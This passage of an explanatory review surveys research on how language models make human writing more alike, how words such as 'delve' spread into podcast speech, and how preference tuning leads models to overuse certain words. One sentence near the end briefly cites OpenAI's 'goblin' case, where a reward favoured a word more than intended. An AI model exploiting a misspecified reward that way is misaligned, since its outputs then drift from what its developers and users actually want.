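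Padmakumar and He compared what the essays argued by having another model reduce each one to a list of key points. They measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT's effect was statistically significant, and it was small, an increase of about 8% over writing alone. This score depends on shared words, so it doesn't fully separate ideas from wording. A second score showed the same pattern using embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers.

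The software logged every keystroke, so the researchers could also trace the source of the similarity. The phrases that people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone. InstructGPT's contributions were more repetitive than GPT-3's, and the five suggestions it offered at a time resembled one another more. The essays were therefore more alike because writers accepted the model's suggestions, not because their own phrasing had changed, at least within a session of three essays. The result also suggests that InstructGPT's later training made its text more repetitive, though one pair of models isn't enough to identify which stage was responsible.

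Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether the same AI suggestions affect people from different cultures equally. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite festival and a public figure they admired, and drafted an email asking for leave. Some saw short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

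The average embedding similarity between Indian and American participants' texts on the same task was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier could tell which country a text came from 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the suggestions changed more than the choice of subject. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth.

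Indian texts written with suggestions came closer to unaided American texts than American texts with suggestions came to unaided Indian ones, but both effects were small. Indians also accepted more of what GPT-4o offered. It supplied an average of 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans, so some of the difference may reflect how much each group relied on the tool. Actual preferences seem to have changed little. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of 24 Indians without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them, nearly the same proportion.

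### Does editing change what a text argues?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these effects also appear when writers draft a text themselves and ask a model only to correct it. The researchers used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for changes ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

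The students' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings a little and in many different directions, while all three models shifted them further and in much the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns and used at least 40% more adjectives. An embedding can shift when only the wording changes, so individual cases are better evidence about meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

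No author could reject that edit, so the test shows how models change a draft but not what people would publish. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of their essay than in the group without a model. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the unaided group.

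Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. The trial shows that heavy use is correlated with neutral essays, but it is weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's position.

### Alike in wording, varied in ideas

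Wording and ideas are hard to measure separately in prose but easier in computer code, because two programs can use different names and layouts to carry out the same method. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where competitors build models to solve the same prediction problem. The contests ran from 2019 to mid-2026.

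The seeds programmers choose show how quickly a default can spread. A seed is an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many programmers already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, when ChatGPT came out, and the share of seeded programs using it rose from about 42% then to 91.9% in May 2026.

Burtch then removed the comments, hid the seeds, and measured how far apart the programs in each contest were. He used word counts to compare the literal code and embeddings to compare the approach. The average distance in literal code began to shrink after ChatGPT's release, falling by about 9% over three and a half years. The distance in approach showed no significant change, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a similar decline. A second measure supports the contrast more firmly. The estimated number of independent ways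 in which the programs in a contest differ fell for literal code but not for approach.

Language models may also have had some effect on how programmers approach problems. In Kaggle contests where more of the code comments looked model-written, programs were more alike in both wording and approach, though the link with approach was about half as strong. Kaggle also rewards people for beating everyone else, so they have much more reason to look for an unusual method than a programmer fixing a routine fault at work.

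Burtch attributes the convergence to people specifying the choices they care about and leaving the rest to the model. The convergence was strongest in variable names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, and absent from the commands that call machine-learning algorithms. The essay experiments fit this account reasonably well. InstructGPT made essays more alike through the text it supplied, and Abdulhai and colleagues found the largest differences among people who had a model do most of the writing.

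If so, a model that only gives advice should have little effect on variety. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 968 people tried to comfort a chatbot playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job. Each person had three conversations. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos of a human coach, some had both and some had neither. Participants still had to write every reply themselves.

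The AI coach made people's replies clearly more empathic, as judged by another model. To check whether the replies also became more alike, the researchers compared each message with the most similar one by another participant in the same situation. By the third conversation, messages from people who had only the AI coach were not significantly less distinctive than messages from people with no training. Messages were slightly but significantly less distinctive among people who had both kinds of coaching, and also among those who had seen only the human coach's videos. Some convergence may come from learning the same skill. When language models played the comforter, their replies were far more alike, with novelty scores of about 0.2, compared with 0.44 for a random sample of people.

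In the coach-only group, only 1.3% of the next conversations contained a whole phrase that the coach had recommended, though a quarter contained at least three consecutive words from one, such as "it sounds like". These results show that a model can improve how people write without making them all write the same thing, but three short conversations are too few to show what months of coaching would do.

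Some people let AI make judgements for them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one such review and one human-written review. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They also commented less on clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale. Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, since both reviews covered the same paper, but reviewers who delegate the job to AI may be more lenient to begin with.

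## Have people begun to speak this way themselves?

Unscripted speech is a better test than published writing of whether people have adopted language models' vocabulary, because speakers have to choose each word themselves. Word counts in published writing can't show whether an author chose "delve" or left it in a chatbot's paragraph. If words that models use especially often become more common in unscripted speech, they have probably entered people's own vocabulary.

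Scripted speech is weaker evidence of a change in how people talk, because the speaker may be reading a model's words aloud. Members of the British Parliament used the phrase "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 times in the same part of 2023, according to PoliticsHome. One Labour MP told the site that ChatGPT tends to open speeches this way. If that explains the increase, the count is evidence about writing.

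### Finding unscripted talk

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in recorded speech. A much larger 2026 version of the study changed the findings, showing that the use of "delve" had fallen back.

The 2026 version starts from 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software first discarded recordings without a real exchange between at least two people. The 2026 version excludes religious podcasts because only 16% of those episodes contained enough dialogue. The researchers told Worldcrunch that they had earlier found a rise in "delve" in religious podcasts.

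Two people can also read a dialogue from a script, so the researchers used a second filter to select spontaneous speech. Three raters, who didn't know the purpose of the study, listened to clips from 399 episodes and noted fillers such as "um", repetitions, corrections and hesitations. A clip counted as spontaneous if it had five or more of these in 30 seconds. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings, and it was right about 90% of the time on episodes not used in training. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

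Yakura and colleagues transcribed all the recordings with one program. YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden jump in "um" from May 2020, probably because the company changed its transcription software. A similar software change in late 2022 could have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The researchers also used a language model to check what the target words meant in context, so that mentions of Taylor Swift didn't count towards "swift".

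### Which words does ChatGPT favour?

To decide which words to follow, the researchers gave scientific abstracts to three OpenAI models and asked them to polish, improve or clarify the text. A word's *GPT score* compares the share of edited abstracts that contain it, $p_{\text{GPT}}$, with the share of the originals, $p_{\text{human}}$:

$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}/(1-p_{\text{GPT}})}{p_{\text{human}}/(1-p_{\text{human}})}\right).$$

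If a word appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and 100 of 1,000 edited versions, its odds of appearing are 1 to 999 before editing and 100 to 900 after, or about 111 times higher. The word's score is the natural logarithm of 111, which is 4.7. A score of zero means the word is as common after editing as before. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, followed by "underscore".

### Building a comparison from other words

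Nobody can observe how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. For abstracts, Kobak and colleagues estimated the equivalent figure by extending each word's earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues used a *synthetic control*, a method best known from a study of California's tobacco control programme, which compared California with a weighted mix of other states whose smoking habits had followed the same path before the programme began. The podcast study likewise compares a word such as "delve" with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

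An example with invented percentages shows how it works. Each row gives the share of episodes that contain a word.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Word B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Half A, half B (the control) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Target word | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

An equal mix of A and B matches the target in every year before ChatGPT's release, although neither resembles it alone. In 2024 the mix gives 2.5%, while the target is at 3.6%, which is 44% higher. This gap is the method's estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

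The actual procedure uses the logarithms of monthly figures over six years. For each target word, it takes the 100 words with the most similar history and weights them to fit the target's history as closely as possible. Yakura and colleagues excluded words that the models clearly favour or avoid, as well as words close in meaning to the target, since "explore" might become rarer because people had switched to "delve". The control for "delve" in science and technology podcasts consists mostly of "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", because the words need only a similar history, not a similar meaning. The control also accounts for changes in podcasting as a whole. If episodes get longer, for example, nearly every word is more likely to turn up in them, so the control rises too.

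To check how easily such a gap arises by chance, the researchers also built a control for each of the 100 comparison words. After the release, no comparison word diverged from its control as much as "delve" did, relative to how closely the word and its control had matched before the release (p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 comparisons).

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table gives the gap between "delve" and its control in two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The earlier period covers months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release.

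| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample not tied to a category | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise in "delve" is well established only in science and technology, where speakers had probably seen the most ChatGPT text. The rise there was broad, since removing the ten shows that used the word most made almost no difference. In business the evidence is borderline, and in the sample not tied to a category the interval easily includes zero. So we can't conclude that English speakers in general took up the word.

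Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, and by May 2026 podcasters were apparently saying it less than they would have without ChatGPT. That month, Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) still listed it among the words showing up more in everyday conversation, based on the study's earlier version.

Use of some other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", has stayed up. Yakura and colleagues examined 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts and measured how much the use of each one sped up or slowed down, relative to its control, in the 18 months after the release. Among the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, use of 28 sped up (13 clearly) and use of eight slowed down (two clearly). At their peak, these 36 words were typically about 50% more common than their controls.

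Word use has changed differently in speech and in writing. "Underscore" kept becoming more common in scientific papers through 2025 but declined in podcasts. Some plain words that models tend to replace, such as "good", also became less common in papers, but the words ChatGPT most underuses showed no matching decline in speech. Both differences make sense if most of the change in papers comes from models editing text, because editing removes words as well as adding them.

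### An experiment with mugs and cups

Podcasts can show that a word spread, but not how any one speaker came to use it. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, asking it questions to work out which of six pictures was the correct one. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms. For some participants it always said "mug" and "to repair", and for others "cup" and "to fix". After each of the 12 rounds, participants described the correct picture aloud.

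The participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Finally, they described pictures they had not seen before, this time without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time (some descriptions contained both words or neither). When the researchers later asked them directly which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

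The researchers randomly assigned which word each person encountered, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. That makes the experiment stronger evidence of causation than the podcast data, but it is much less relevant to whether people pick up "delve". The researchers chose pairs of familiar words that were about equally formal, and someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" hasn't learned a new word or adopted a new tone. The delay was also only minutes, so the result could reflect a word still fresh in mind rather than a lasting habit.

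The task itself may have encouraged repetition. Participants had already said many of the chatbot's words aloud during the game, so they were partly repeating themselves. They also believed another player would later use their descriptions, which gave them a reason to keep labels that had worked. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as "entrenchment", meaning that repeated exposure had strengthened the words in long-term memory. Confirming this would require testing participants days or weeks later.

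People also copy one another's words in conversation, and the effect here was about as large as in studies of human pairs. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) notes that people also adapted their words and intonation to the talking computers of early dialogue research. But in *Mind the Style* (2026), where people talked to one of two versions of a chatbot, the friendlier version used more positive words and there was no clear evidence that its users adopted them. A chatbot that keeps using the word "mug" for 12 rounds is an unusually strong influence.

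### Do other recordings show the same thing?

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted speech on a much smaller scale. They chose 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, including *Lex Fridman* and *Radiolab*, and took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. They searched the resulting 22.1 million words for 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models. Fourteen of these, including "underscore", never occurred.

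The other 20 became moderately more common as a group, and the increase was statistically significant. Among 87 synonyms that models don't particularly favour, 42 rose and 45 fell, with no significant change overall. The results for individual words are less tidy:

| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | After 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141%* |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140%* |
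| meticulous | 0.5 | 1.0 | +126% |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37%* |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18%* |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The figure for "delve" is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found in the same kind of podcast, but here it could be chance because so few people said the word. "Boast" went from about 9 uses to 23 in the whole collection. Some of the change in the group result may also reflect the host and guests of one show, *Lex Fridman*. Its episodes grew longer, so it supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards.

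The two podcast studies agree on "surpass", "boast" and "meticulous" but disagree on "crucial", which rose relative to its control in the larger study. Anderson and colleagues counted every use and compared raw rates, while Yakura and colleagues counted episodes containing each word and compared the trend with that of similar words. The results may differ because a word can become rarer but decline less than its control. Still, the disagreement is a good reason to trust the overall pattern more than the result for any single word.

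Talks given from notes provide weaker evidence, but much more of it. In 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions, Yakura and colleagues found that "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all became more common after ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared talks at machine-learning conferences with abstracts from the same conferences. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "enhance", had become more common in both by 2024, but the increase was smaller in the talks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may have used a model to prepare their talk or slides.

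All of these changes are small compared with those in writing. "Delve" rose by just under half in science and technology podcasts, while in MDPI papers it became about ten times as common between 2022 and 2024. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the sharp rise in writing came mostly from people using models as tools, not from a change in their own vocabulary. The comparison supports Kobak and colleagues' assumption that, in 2024, few authors were using marker words without a model's help.

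### Could something else explain the rise?

Some model-written scripts must have passed the filters, because podcast hosts read out advertisements and prepared questions, and the spontaneity classifier makes mistakes. Suppose that one in ten of the episodes it kept was scripted, and that "delve" was equally common in scripted and unscripted episodes before ChatGPT. To produce a 44% rise by themselves, the scripted episodes would need to contain the word 5.4 times as often as before. That is a large increase, but a possible one given the word's tenfold rise in MDPI papers. The decline of "underscore" is better evidence against this explanation. Models overuse it almost as much as "delve", so model-written scripts should have made it more common in podcasts too.

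Anderson and colleagues point out that many marker words were already becoming more common before 2022, and that models may have learned to favour words that were in fashion. In that case ChatGPT would have amplified a trend without starting it. A synthetic control can account for a steady rise, because the comparison words were rising at the same rate. It can't account for a word that was about to surge for unrelated reasons, as "awesome" once did.

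The timing makes such a coincidence less likely. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, and on average, use of the words with the highest GPT scores did not accelerate after any of them. Without ChatGPT's influence, many unrelated words would have had to accelerate at about the same time and also happen to be the ones with the highest GPT scores. That is hard to believe, but the timing doesn't prove that hearing or reading model text caused the change, and Juzek says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show".

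A change of topic can also raise a word's frequency. "Align" probably became more common in science podcasts because guests were discussing how to align AI with human values. When Yakura and colleagues ranked words by how clearly their frequency had changed, ignoring GPT scores, "pandemic" and "vaccine" had fallen, while "python" and "gpu" (the type of chip that runs AI models) had risen. This doesn't explain "boast" and "meticulous", which don't belong to any topic. It may account for a little of the rise in "delve", since hosts who joke about ChatGPT's frequent use of the word also say it themselves. Technology podcasts in 2024 probably contained more of these jokes than sports podcasts did.

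Even if model text caused the rise, the speakers need not have used a chatbot. According to Fortune (2025), the linguist Emily Bender thinks that people who avoid AI can still repeat its wording because so much of what they read contains it. They could also pick it up from colleagues. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours' choice between two words. A single source that always used one word and reached many speakers at once shifted the word choice even of those who had no contact with it. The simulation shows that indirect spread is possible, but not that it happened. None of the podcast data records which speakers used ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues say that settling the matter would take a long study of individuals that records what they read and how they talk.

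### Do speakers now avoid "delve"?

Some of the fall after mid-2024 probably came from changes in the models. Yakura and colleagues measured how editing by a model changed the odds of "delve" appearing in an abstract. The odds rose about 380-fold with GPT-3.5, 100-fold with GPT-4 Turbo and 40-fold with GPT-4o, but fell to about 0.7 times the original with GPT-5, which uses "delve" slightly less than human authors do. GPT-5 also no longer overuses most of the other signature words.

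GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the default for free users in May 2024, at about the time "delve" peaked in podcasts. But GPT-4o still uses the word far more than people do, multiplying its odds by 40. And when people encounter a word less often, their own use of it should fall back towards its earlier level, not below it.

Yakura and colleagues suggest that many speakers began to avoid "delve" after the press and social media made it known as a sign of AI. People choose words partly to show who they are, and few podcast guests want to be associated with a chatbot. This would explain why "delve" has declined while the less notorious "boast" and "meticulous" have lasted. If weaker exposure were the only cause, all three words should have declined.

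The evidence that "delve" has fallen below its old level is weaker than the evidence that it rose. The confidence interval excludes zero only in the sample not tied to a category. The estimated fall is largest in sports, where the word had never risen. People can avoid a word they never adopted, so this is consistent with avoidance, but it may also mean that the controls have become unreliable. The period they were fitted to had ended more than three years before April 2026, and words such as "dose" and "Mars" have trends of their own.

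The clearest signs that people deliberately remove AI's habits come from writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a model's drafts to suit their own style. They deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes, which many people now associate with chatbots. They less often removed lesser-known habits such as "exploring" and "guiding", deleting each only twice out of some 15 to 30 occurrences. "Delve" didn't occur in any text written for the study. Speakers have less time than editors to notice such words, because they have to catch "delve" before saying it. Neither podcast study asked speakers whether they do this.

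## Why do tuned models prefer certain words?

"Delves" appeared about once in every five million words of biomedical abstracts from 2020, so a model that had only learned to imitate such text would hardly ever use it. Preference tuning is the most likely reason chatbots came to use it so often. Most of the evidence is indirect, because the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their raters' choices or the versions of a model from before and after each stage of training.

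### Twenty-one words in search of a cause

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, called models' preference for certain words "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation". They first looked for words that models had probably made more common. They took the words that had become significantly more frequent in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and picked the 50 with the largest increases that had no obvious explanation, such as a new disease. They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. GPT-3.5 used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had, including "delves", "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

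These words are probably less common in the text GPT-3.5 learned from than in the text it writes, so their frequency in the training data wouldn't explain why it prefers them. Juzek and Ward couldn't examine OpenAI's training data, so they searched four large collections of English. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts, but only 3.2 times in preprint abstracts, 0.8 times in a collection of mostly news, 0.5 times on Wikipedia and 0.3 times in PubMed. Some other part of the training data could be full of the word, but that seems unlikely.

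Juzek and Ward also found no sign that the network's architecture was responsible. They compared the base version of Llama 2 with the tuned chat version, which has the same architecture, by measuring how predictable human abstracts and GPT-3.5's versions were for each model. Lower scores mean more predictable text. For the base model, the human abstracts were slightly more predictable (1.616 against 1.633), while for the tuned model, GPT-3.5's were clearly more predictable (0.886 against 1.051). Something in post-training had therefore moved Llama 2 towards GPT-3.5's way of writing. But GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words, and the shift was less than half as large in Llama 3.

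To test the role of human feedback, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two GPT-3.5 abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, a statistically significant difference. In the remaining pairs they had no clear preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also criticise their own materials, because GPT-3.5 had to use the words it was given even where they didn't fit, which could make an abstract read badly.

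### The same model before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward's next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base and tuned versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words. The table gives uses per million words for some of the words that increased most.

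| Word | Base model | Tuned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32-fold |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27-fold |

The base model used "nuanced" only once or twice (0.6 per million), so the size of the word's increase is very imprecise. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on the subject. The general pattern is more reliable than these individual figures. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 28 were more common in the tuned model's text. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, it used 813 significantly more than the human writers had in the real second halves. So tuning did more than correct a base model that used these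 words too little.

Besides preference tuning, the tuned version of Llama also went through SFT, safety training, and training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words, but that dismisses SFT too quickly. If other models wrote the example answers, as they did for most of Tülu 3's, a model could pick up "nuanced" by imitating them before preference tuning began. The prompt could matter too, because it told the models to continue an academic article, which a tuned model treats as an instruction and a base model treats as text to extend. Post-training is the likely source of the overuse, but this comparison can't show which stage caused it.

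Another reason to suspect post-training is that the favourite words can change abruptly from one model to the next. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. Neither the architecture nor ordinary English obviously explains these changes. Part of the explanation could be that raters had grown tired of "delve", or that OpenAI deliberately corrected for it.

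### Do raters favour these words?

Preference tuning can promote a word only if raters tend to choose the answers that contain it. To improve on the test in India, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by its vocabulary, giving the most weight to words whose use tuning had increased most. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one of similar length, then used the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score.

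They discarded any version that contained one of the 21 words from their first study, since participants might recognise those. The experiment therefore tested other words, such as "nuanced", and provides no evidence on whether raters ever liked "delve".

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They chose the versions rich in the favoured words 52.4% of the time, across 4,039 choices.

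Those choices come from just over half of the participants. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 people (46.8%) because 158 failed checks that told them to click a particular button, 18 answered implausibly fast and 11 completed too few pairs. The researchers say this rate is in line with similar online studies. Excluding people who click at random makes sense, but some real raters are also rushed, and Juzek and Ward suspect that rushed raters take certain words as a sign of quality. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people in whom the effect is strongest.

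The result is also less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.01) implies. That test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgements. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They report this as highly significant, but they compare it with zero rather than the 50% expected from raters with no preference. The estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

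Unexpectedly, the word-rich version won less often when it contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most: 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. They suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", now stands out to readers. If so, people recruited after these words became notorious are a poor guide to the preferences of the raters whose choices shaped the models.

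### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A lean of 52.4% to 47.6% looks far too small to explain a 29-fold increase in "underscore". Preference tuning can magnify it, though. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$\ln\frac{52.4}{47.6} \approx 0.096.$$

The idealised optimum weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the ratio of the word-rich text's probability to the plainer text's grows by a factor of $e^{0.096/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last two columns show the effect when the starting model produces the word-rich text 50% or 1% of the time and the plainer text otherwise.

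| $\beta$ | Factor | Share after tuning, from 50% | Share after tuning, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |

With a weak penalty, tuning turns a preference too slight for any one rater to notice into a clear habit. More ratings would measure the 52.4% more precisely, but the tuning objective would still magnify it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) likewise argue that more preference data doesn't remove the loss of variety that preference tuning can cause.

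Participants chose between whole texts that differed in many words, so the 0.096 reflects all of those differences together. If ten words contributed equally to it, each would increase by a factor of only about 1.2 at $\beta$ = 0.05. Even if a single word accounted for the entire preference, a 29-fold rise would require a $\beta$ below 0.03.

So the measured preference probably doesn't explain all of the change in Llama's vocabulary. Llama's original raters may have had stronger preferences than the participants, or the model may have learned some of the words from its SFT examples. A reward can also favour a word more strongly than anyone intended, as in OpenAI's "goblin" case.

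### A liking for familiar text

Raters may also have a broader leaning towards text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people come to like what they have met before, and judge a statement more favourably if it is easy to process. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. Leaving out random noise, their formula for the reward is

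$$r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward typical text over and above its quality.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59% chance. Going from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical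 raised that chance by 17 to 19 percentage points.

In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4, raters chose the more typical answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence because those pairs weren't matched for correctness, and good answers may be more predictable. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the bias measured there may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

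Putting this reward into the formula for the idealised optimum gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, an exponent above 1 shifts probability toward those that were already more likely. With an exponent of 2, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Raters' preference for familiar text would therefore narrow a model's output even if the reward model learned their choices perfectly.

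Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of equal length, $\alpha$ must therefore be divided by the number of tokens in each. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens and about 1.6 for answers of ten. Without this conversion it would be 6.7, a far larger effect. On these figures, typicality bias matters much more for a name or a one-line joke than for an essay.

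Typicality bias also explains stock phrases better than it explains "delve". It favours wording the base model was already likely to use, and Llama's base model used "underscore" about four times in a million words. In most sentences a plainer verb such as "show" would be more typical, so the bias should make "underscore" less common. It could make a rare word more common only in the few contexts where that word is already the most likely choice. Zhang and colleagues mainly study why tuned models give such similar answers.

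Juzek and Ward offer two possible explanations that better fit the preference for rare, formal words. Someone who skims an unfamiliar text may judge it by its vocabulary, because checking its content takes longer. Raters also tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models, so the raters' choices may reflect a change already under way in younger people's English. Neither study tested these explanations, which would require comparing hurried raters with careful ones, or younger raters with older ones.

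### Did "delve" come from African English?

According to the news site TheCable, Nigerian users criticized the writer Paul Graham for posting on X that the word "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. In an April 2024 *Guardian* column, Alex Hern linked the word to the people who rate chatbots' answers. Many of these raters work in African countries, and models might have learned "delve" from them if it is more common in the English used there.

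Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. Most of the samples contain only about a million words, so they could easily be too small to show a difference in a word as rare as "delve".

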